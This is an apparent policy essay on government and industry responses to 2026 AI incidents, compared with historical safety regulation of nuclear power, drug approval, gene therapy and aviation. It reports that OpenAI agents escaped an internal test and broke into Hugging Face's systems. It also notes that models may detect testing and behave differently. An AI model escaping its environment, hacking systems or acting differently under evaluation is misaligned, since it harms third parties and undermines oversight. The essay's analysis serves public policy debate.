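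The strike was visceral and sudden, but whether AI was to blame is in dispute, and the backlash did not keep AI out of the American military. In May, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* listed seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that had signed agreements letting the Pentagon use their AI models. Anthropic had resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Nothing links these agreements to Minab, but they show that the company asking for tighter limits was falling behind its competitors in military business.

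### The Hugging Face incident

The US government had started to pay more attention to frontier models before the summer. In June, an executive order from President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Companies could decline, and the government gained no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

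In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. The next day, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* asked whether the incident would finally lead to AI safety regulation.

The incident met the attribution condition better than almost any disaster could, because the developer said its own models were responsible. It was much less visceral, since most people had never heard of Hugging Face and no hospital or airport had to close. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded by asking OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. He also asked OpenAI to publish the details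 of the hack so that others could study them.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signers passed 1,200 within days. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI development (statement reprinted in TheZvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

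It is hard to say how much of this the incident caused. TheZvi thinks the case for the letter was already sound before anyone learned of the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum to a summer of unsettling advances in capability. It also reports that AI developers increasingly agreed a slowdown might soon be necessary, though no laboratory wanted to slow down alone. In Kingdon's terms, the incident supplied the problem, but there was not yet a developed proposal, only a request for someone to develop one.

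Trump responded by suggesting further controls on AI, according to Semafor. On August 4, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies to review a draft framework for vetting frontier models before release. Participation would be voluntary, and Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that only selected companies would know the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, adds that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. Without access to the framework, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had followed it.

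OpenAI's own response was more concrete. It paused some of its training for two weeks and announced new security protocols, Forlini (2026) reported on August 18 in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The pause was voluntary and applied to one company. This fits the argument that a company becomes more careful when it can lose money over an incident, but its rivals do not become more careful.

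Some rules were already in force, as California and New York had both passed laws on frontier AI in 2025. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws said on September 3 that the summer's incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's nonprofit duties, argues that OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general cover exactly the kind of decisions that led to the incident. By mid-November, according to the Los Angeles Times, California was accusing OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by testing models without safeguards. A state can pursue such a complaint without waiting for Congress.

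### September's promises

The companies later disagreed about slowing down. In September, Amodei published a detailed plan for slowing development, with help from governments and outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported pacing, and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, so there was disagreement within companies as well as between them.

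Trump was moving in the other direction. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). But his government was talking to China about the danger. Talks with President Xi Jinping in May had ended with nothing signed (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Xi's later state visit to Washington brought what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

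On September 26, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. The agreement does not limit what either country may build, but the channel could still be valuable after a disaster. If an AI agent from one country damaged a power grid in the other, officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

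Three days later, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, signed the White House Accord. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to read the reports. The controls should cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, the danger exposed in July.

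Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and gives the government no new powers. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the text allows for turning its steps into law later. Musk compared the arrangement to companies "grading each other's homework", which he preferred to each company grading only its own. Such promises can still affect behaviour, because a company that falsely claimed to comply might be sued under existing laws for misleading investors or customers. On the day before the signing, OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because it fell short of safety standards in internal tests, according to *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

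The accord now has deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to create their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they are no more enforceable than the rest of the accord.

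In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, but Trump could veto such a law, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. The bill still matters because it gives politicians a text to amend after a crisis.

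### The November outages

On Friday, November 13, a fault in the air traffic control network stopped flights across the United States. In the same week or so, Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase's banking services, Apple, Marriott and an internal National Security Agency network also had outages. The Microsoft failure affected hundreds of millions of users, and the air traffic halt disrupted more than 18,000 flights, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). Unlike the July incident, these outages directly affected ordinary people.

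*Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on November 18, security and intelligence leaders told a House committee that nobody had attacked the systems. They blamed routine maintenance and patching, which is the repair of known software flaws. Some experts were unconvinced. The Los Angeles Times quotes T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, as calling pure coincidence "statistically improbable". Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common cause very unlikely but could not rule it out. A run of failures also looks more remarkable than it is if journalists start reporting outages they would have ignored a month earlier.

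Senator Mark Warner suggested a more indirect link to AI. AI tools now find software flaws so quickly that companies and agencies have to patch many systems at once, which can break older ones. This is compatible with the official denials, since patching would still have caused the outages. Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that this explanation was likely. If they are right, AI contributed to the outages by helping defenders find flaws, not through harmful behavior by a model.

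But the explanation does not fit the air traffic failure. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the trouble began on October 21, when a contractor tried to install new equipment in Arkansas as part of a long modernisation programme. The contractor tried again on November 13, unaware of a fault in the main fibre-optic line, and forced the change through. The backup line then flooded the network with signals. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* finds no sign that AI was to blame and says 68 similar devices had caused no trouble elsewhere.

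The political response followed Kingdon's theory closely and did not restrict AI. The administration already wanted to modernise air traffic control, and in December its officials cited the failure when they asked Congress for $50 billion to do so. Lawmakers from both parties asked for a detailed breakdown, and some pointed out that billions from an earlier $12.5 billion remained unspent. The transportation secretary called for an investigation of the contractor. The White House also replaced its national cyber director, although Axios reported that he left on good terms.

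### Guardrails and chip controls

On November 19, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The next day in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody said what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start.

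Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. The two versions are compatible, but the American one is narrower. Judging by Minab, a general promise of human involvement would also be easy to keep without changing much.

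Meanwhile, on November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect competition over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

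After a run of incidents, a government can become more afraid of AI and conclude that its rival should have less of it. American chip controls may slow China and so slightly reduce the overall speed of development. But they don't make American laboratories more careful, and they may make the Chinese government less willing to believe that guardrails are meant for both countries.

By December 5, 2026, the main responses stood as follows.

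| Response | Month | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Government review of models before release | June | Voluntary |
| White House vetting framework | August | Voluntary and unpublished |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Announced in August | Voluntary |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | September | Agreed between governments; sets no limits on AI |
| White House Accord | September | Voluntary, with deadlines added in December |
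| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | A bill, not a law |
| Tighter chip controls | November | Binding |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | November | Announced |
| US-China "joint guardrails" | November | Announced, without details |

### What would a larger disaster change?

Of these federal measures, only the chip controls had legal force, and they restrict a rival's access to AI rather than what American companies may build. But less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, which is too soon to conclude that disasters do not bring strict rules. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress took 17 months to pass a law, even though it had already spent years discussing it. The Congress elected in November had not yet met.

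The year also lacked the kind of event assumed in the strict world. Many children died in Minab, but the part AI played is in dispute. OpenAI's agents were plainly responsible for the July break-in, but it did little harm that the public could see. The November outages disrupted ordinary life, but their link to AI was indirect at most. If an AI system clearly caused a disaster that killed thousands of people, the response might not simply be a larger version of the response to any of these events. It would also depend on who was in power, and the events of 2026 showed the reactions of only one American president, whose position changed several times that year.

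Even then, the rules might target the wrong problem. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that engineers could trace the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew to probable causes such as damaged wiring, and redesign the spacecraft. Aviation officials traced November's ground stop to a router within weeks. AI developers can record what a model did, but they often cannot explain why. After a large disaster, politicians would be under pressure to act before anyone had a good explanation, and would probably choose from existing proposals.

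That would make some results more likely than others in the United States. The government could quickly make the 30-day review compulsory, or turn the accord's audits into law, as the accord's text already allows. It could use the incident channel to contact Beijing on the first day. A ban on frontier training would be a much larger step, but lawmakers could start from the Sanders and Casar bill. The American and Chinese governments have not agreed on a draft treaty. Unless they write one beforehand, a disaster could lead each country to adopt strict rules at home well before the two agreed on any together.

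## What did strict rules do to other technologies?

Many governments have adopted strict domestic rules after a disaster, with very different results. Nuclear power almost stopped growing in the United States and Western Europe, while air travel became far safer as it expanded more than tenfold. Development of medicines and gene therapy slowed and later recovered. The important points in each case are which rules followed, what burdens they imposed, what harm they prevented and whether the technology recovered.

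### Nuclear power's troubles before the accidents

On March 28, 1979, equipment failures and operator mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody was hurt. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that people nearby received less radiation on average than they get from natural sources in two days. The American regulator then required changes to equipment, control rooms and training, including at plants still under construction. No company won approval to build a new reactor in the United States until 2012.

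The industry was already in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident, though. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes a 1968 government report that found costs rising. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, finds that construction costs rose by 190% across the 48 American reactors that companies began from 1967 and finished before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Demand for electricity was also growing too slowly to justify all the plants that utilities had announced.

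The accident made unfinished reactors much slower and more expensive to build. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites a finding that they typically cost 2.8 times as much to build as reactors finished earlier and took 2.2 times as long. He blames safety requirements that changed during construction, which forced companies to redesign and rebuild. Some of the difference may have other causes, since many of the reactors still unfinished in 1979 were already late.

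These figures come from a study of 349 reactors in seven countries, summarized in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The study uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each reactor were built in a single night. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object to this and to the choice of data in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. Leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delay. If a utility borrows at 8% a year and spends evenly over construction, interest adds about 27% to the cost of a reactor that takes six years to build, and about 73% to one that takes 2.2 times as long. If the slower reactor also had 2.8 times the overnight cost, it would cost about 3.8 times as much in total.

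Poberejsky and Gex think the accident was decisive. Between 1980 and 1984, companies cancelled 32 American reactors that were already under construction. They had cancelled only three at that stage before the accident. But high interest rates and weak demand, both problems in the early 1980s, could also have led utilities to abandon half-built reactors. Rising costs would most likely have ended the boom anyway, and the new rules probably turned a slowdown into a halt.

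The response to Three Mile Island also did some good. American nuclear companies set up an institute in 1979 to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned. American reactors produced about 60% of their maximum output until 1985 and about 90% by 2000, because training and maintenance improved. Meanwhile, new plants became almost impossible to finance.

### The deaths from burning fossil fuels instead

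Coal power causes far more deaths than nuclear power, mostly through air pollution. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) uses the following estimates, which are based on European data and include accidents.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity |
|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 |
| Natural gas | 2.82 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 |

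Kharecha and Hansen calculate that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900. The true number of prevented deaths could be about four times higher or lower, because the death rates for coal and gas are uncertain. They also assume that coal would have replaced about 95% of the nuclear electricity. If gas had replaced all of it, the number of prevented deaths would be about a tenth as large. Critics accused Kharecha and Hansen of treating nuclear power as the only serious alternative to fossil fuels, which they denied in a published response (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013).

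The 1.84 million figure measures the benefit of the reactors that countries built, and leaves out the deaths that more reactors could have prevented. By the same death rates, a large reactor that produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year prevents about 225 deaths a year if it replaces coal, or about 22 if it replaces gas. If the 32 reactors cancelled in the early 1980s had each produced that much for 30 years, they would have prevented roughly 216,000 deaths by replacing coal, or 21,000 by replacing gas. Poberejsky and Gex estimate a much higher 2.3 million premature deaths in the United States. They assume that without the accident, reactors would have become about three times as powerful and nuclear power would have supplied 94% of the grid, which is very optimistic for an industry that was already struggling.

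The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 was far more serious than Three Mile Island. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned for days. As Kharecha and Hansen note, the UN's radiation committee had conclusively attributed 43 deaths to radiation by 2006. A UN-backed group projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Engineers corrected the design faults in other Soviet reactors of the same type, and governments agreed to warn one another of future accidents.

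*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) finds that reactor construction slowed immediately after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. In the United States, fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians, and these donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against it. This matches Birkland's finding that a disaster changes policy when organised groups use it, including groups with something to gain.

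Makarin and colleagues also find that countries kept older reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that such reactors had more accidents. The reaction to Chernobyl may therefore have left some countries with fewer but more dangerous reactors. They estimate that the worldwide decline in construction caused the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution, but warn against taking this number literally. Democracies were also richer, and their demand for electricity grew more slowly, so Chernobyl may not explain the whole difference.

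### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

Germany offers better evidence because its government shut working reactors for political reasons. It had planned to close them all by 2022, but in 2010 it allowed them to run longer. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Within months, Germany had closed eight of its 17 reactors and returned to the 2022 deadline.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from power plants to predict what each would have produced without the closures. On average, the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. The extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. The study valued each life at $7.9 million, so these deaths made up $8.7 billion of the estimated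 total cost of about $12 billion a year.

The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The estimate of 1,100 deaths comes from the earlier version, so it may be too high. If it is right, an accident with 4,000 eventual deaths would have to happen in Germany about every three and a half years to kill as many people. This comparison leaves out some benefits of closing reactors, such as less radioactive waste and no risk of having to abandon a contaminated town, but the published study still finds that the costs exceed the benefits.

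Even so, 81% of Germans in 2015 supported the closures. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that people remember a nuclear accident, while doctors can rarely trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station.

Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima. Electricity became more expensive, so people used less heating and more of them died in very cold weather. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that these deaths would exceed the accident's own toll within about four years. They report that toll as an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The abstract of their revised paper, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the finding about cold weather but drops this comparison, so the link between higher prices and deaths is better supported than the exact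 number of deaths.

Nuclear power has only partly recovered. According to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, the world had 420 working reactors in 1989 and 443 in 2019. China has built many since the 1990s, and Makarin and colleagues report that its recent ones each took four to six years to build. But many countries had lost the political support, money or skilled workers to build reactors.

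### The drug law that followed thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, thought the manufacturer had tested it too little and refused to approve it. Seidman notes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that the company had still given more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 American doctors for "experimental" use. About 20,000 patients took them, and ten American babies were born with deformities as a result. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

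A 1938 law already required companies to show that a drug was safe, but they could sell it if the FDA did not object in time. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug also worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. Congress also gave the FDA control over tests on people, including a requirement for patients' consent.

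The law only partly addressed the thalidomide disaster. Supervising human tests could have protected the American women who received the tablets. But the requirement to prove effectiveness came from hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had begun in 1959 about expensive drugs of doubtful value. It did not address thalidomide's danger, since the drug did work as a sedative. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the usual animal tests would have missed the danger. Kefauver's reform was a ready-made proposal of the kind Kingdon describes, and it won enough votes to pass because of the disaster.

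### Peltzman's finding and the replies to it

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the law, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many there would have been without the law, he assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, N*, which grows with sales of drugs and doctors' services. If N is the number they already have, the number they introduce each year is

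k(N* − N).

Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated k at 0.67, meaning that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, around 25 more than actually appeared. Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly, is a useful comparison. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain before the law, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

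Having fewer new drugs matters only if some of the missing ones would have worked. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a useless drug, so he compared demand for new drugs when they first appeared with demand four years later. Demand fell little, so he concluded that patients had not been wasting much money. By his estimates, which Seidman summarizes, the law saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost patients $300 million to $400 million through the loss of new drugs and information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. He put the net loss at $250 million to $350 million a year, equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

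The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before the law. Peltzman had allowed for this, and his model explained most of the fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The FDA's better argument was that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the FDA's definition of "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a decline. The FDA also said Americans lacked no valuable drug that was "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this claim was nearly circular, since the FDA decided which drugs were known to be safe and effective.

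Senator Gaylord Nelson questioned whether doctors' prescriptions could show that a drug worked. Later evidence supports him. The FDA reviewed more than 3,000 drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and found about 1,050 of them ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing many of these for years, so Peltzman's test probably missed much of the waste. But if three in ten of his 25 missing drugs a year would have been useless, about 17 might still have helped somebody. His model also used only 15 years of data.

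William Wardell, a pharmacologist, made a more specific case by listing drugs that British doctors could prescribe and American doctors could not. He concluded that Britain had gained more from faster access than it had lost through side effects. One of these drugs, practolol, was a heart medicine with some advantages over its American alternative, but Britain withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens. American caution had protected patients from practolol, even if it had led to deaths in other cases.

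Wardell's evidence changed policy, unlike Peltzman's. The FDA approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them. Managers removed this and other bottlenecks, and in 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew its earlier denials. Congress later used fees on companies to fund more reviewers, and the FDA created faster routes for drugs against serious diseases. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the rapid approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

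The number of new drugs has recovered, and the FDA approved 50 in 2024, but each one costs much more to develop. According to the Cato Institute, developing a drug already cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Thalidomide returned in 1998 to treat a complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict precautions against pregnancy.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

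Gene therapy treats a disease by giving a patient's cells a working gene, usually inside a modified virus. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with such a virus. The virus had triggered a severe immune reaction.

The FDA found that the researchers had treated him even though his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit. They had not promptly reported side effects in earlier patients, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving similar viruses. In January 2000 the FDA stopped all the gene therapy trials at the university's institute. When the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked other researchers about trials with this type of virus, it learned of 691 serious medical events. Researchers had reported only 39 of them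 as promptly as the rules required. The two agencies then demanded closer monitoring of trials.

Research continued elsewhere, and in 2000 French doctors reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of babies who would otherwise have faced repeated, deadly infections. Some of these children then developed leukaemia, and in January 2003 the FDA halted 27 American trials that used similar methods. In the French trial and a similar one in London, five of 20 children eventually developed leukaemia, and one died.

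Both problems had causes that researchers could study. In the children with leukaemia, the virus had inserted itself beside a gene that can promote cancer. Researchers then designed new viruses that were less likely to switch such genes on. Others switched to a different kind of virus that provoked weaker immune reactions. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012. The FDA approved one for an inherited form of blindness in 2017, one for a fatal muscle-wasting disease of infants in 2019, and two for sickle cell disease in 2023. The 2019 treatment uses a virus discovered in the laboratory of James Wilson, who had led the institute where Gelsinger died.

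The delay harmed patients, since children with the muscle disease usually died before the age of two. But nobody can attribute all 18 years between Gelsinger's death and the 2017 approval to the rules, because investors also lost interest and the viruses available in 1999 were not good enough for most of the later treatments. In 2019 the NIH stopped its separate reviews of gene therapy trials because the FDA's reviews had made them unnecessary.

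### How flying became safer as it grew

Aviation has the best record of the four. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that airline passengers' chance of dying on a flight, worldwide, fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968 to 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. About 12,900 of the passengers in 2019 would have died at the old rate, compared with about 330 at the new one.

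Better engines, radar and training all helped make flying safer, and accident investigations helped engineers and airlines decide what to improve. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as happens in flight. The metal cracked after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Rival manufacturers used the findings to build stronger aircraft.

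In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not write the rules, so it can criticise the regulator freely. Under international standards, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators publish their findings, so the manufacturer's competitors and foreign regulators can act on them.

Airlines also learned to share their near misses. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misread its instructions while approaching Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 the United States created a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, which largely protects pilots from penalties if they promptly report an honest mistake.

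The Boeing 737 Max shows how these protections can fail. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) attributes Boeing's conduct to pressure to catch up with its rival Airbus. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had handed much of the safety approval to Boeing's own employees. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software and a plane crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis afterward estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The FAA still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a repair. In March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

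Countries around the world then grounded the Max. The American grounding lasted 20 months, while Boeing changed the software and the FAA tested it. Congress also tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers. The investigators had identified the problem quickly, but their independence helped little while the FAA depended on Boeing.

### Why some rules improved a technology and others stopped it

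The table below compares the cases on four features. The ratings are judgements.

| | Clear causes | Repeatable tests | Small accidents to learn from | Rules that people loosened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Usually | Yes | Many | Often | Safer and much larger |
| Drugs | Often | Yes | Yes, in early trials | Yes, after a decade or more | Slower, then recovered |
| Gene therapy | Yes | Partly | Few, some of them fatal | Yes | Slower, then recovered |
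| Nuclear power | Yes | For parts, rarely for whole plants | Yes, at existing plants | Seldom | Safer plants, but few new ones in the West |

Investigators understood the causes of the Three Mile Island accident well, but a company still had to spend billions of dollars and wait about a decade to show that a new reactor was safe and affordable. An aircraft maker can test a new part thousands of times in that period. Regulators also changed the requirements during construction, so a design that was acceptable at the start might not be by the end.

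The more successful rules specified what evidence people needed to continue. The FDA's requirements were expensive, but a drug that met them could go on sale. The grounded 737 Max could fly again once it passed its tests. Germany's nuclear phase-out had no such condition, so even a perfectly safe reactor would have had to close. A permanent ban can still be right if no possible evidence would make a technology acceptable, but it removes the reason to look for a safer version.

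Before a rule is loosened, someone also has to notice the harm it does. Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner who could not find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, although hearings about drugs it had approved were frequent. Officials could expect public blame for a dangerous drug, but not for the deaths of patients who never received a useful one. Wardell showed those losses by naming drugs that were available in Britain. In the strict world, nobody could name the cures that a banned AI system would have found, unless a country outside the treaty continued the research, as Britain did with drugs.

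### Where AI differs

Officials had time to correct the rules for these technologies. The FDA took 12 years to admit that its approvals were too slow, and 18 years passed between Gelsinger's death and a gene therapy for inherited blindness. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, a 20-month pause like the grounding of the 737 Max would now cover as much progress as the company used to make in more than three years. A rule written for one generation of models could be both too weak for the next and needlessly strict for the old one.

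AI is also much easier to copy than an aircraft. Airlines knew where every 737 Max was, and only Boeing could build more. A developer can similarly withdraw or repair a model that runs only in its own data centres, but not one whose weights it has published. Strict rules are therefore most useful before a developer publishes a model's weights, which is also when there is the least evidence of what the model will do.

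AI is also harder to test than aircraft. A fuselage cracks in a water tank just as it would in the air, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and its developers often cannot explain its failures. Any proposal for aviation-style testing of AI would have to address both problems. AI companies also have stronger reasons to keep their findings secret. An airline gives away little by warning a rival about a mountain, but Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's report because it might have helped competitors build more powerful models.

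The biggest difference is that some AI faults might be impossible to undo. After Chernobyl, engineers could study the accident and repair similar reactors. Because the worst nuclear accidents were limited, researchers can reasonably compare their death tolls with deaths from coal smoke and conclude that closing reactors did more harm than good. That conclusion would not apply to a technology that might permanently escape human control, because a small reduction in that risk could justify a long delay. But a long ban on uses of AI whose failures people can contain, such as software that reads mammograms, could repeat Germany's mistake.

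## Does secrecy make AI safer?

Aviation investigators publish what they learn from a crash, and rival manufacturers use it. Under strict control, governments would want AI developers to share far less. Whether that would protect people depends on what the developers withhold. Locking up a model's weights keeps a tool away from criminals, but hiding a failed safety test may only prevent the regulator from acting.

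| What is secret | Danger that secrecy can reduce | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Criminals copy the model and remove its safeguards | Outsiders cannot run or study the model independently |
| Research methods | Rivals catch up, leaving the leader less time for care | Outside researchers find fewer mistakes |
| Capabilities | Close rivals hurry, and attackers learn what is possible | Governments and the public cannot prepare |
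| Safety findings | Attackers learn how to get round a safeguard | Other developers repeat the fault |
| Incidents | Others imitate the attack before anyone repairs the flaw | Victims cannot protect themselves, and nobody else learns |

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Bostrom (2016) examined these trade-offs in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu still regularly presented their latest AI research at conferences. He mostly uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas promptly. He expects openness to do good in the short term, because code costs almost nothing to copy and more people can use it. The longer-term effect on progress is less clear, since a company that cannot keep its discoveries to itself may spend less on research.

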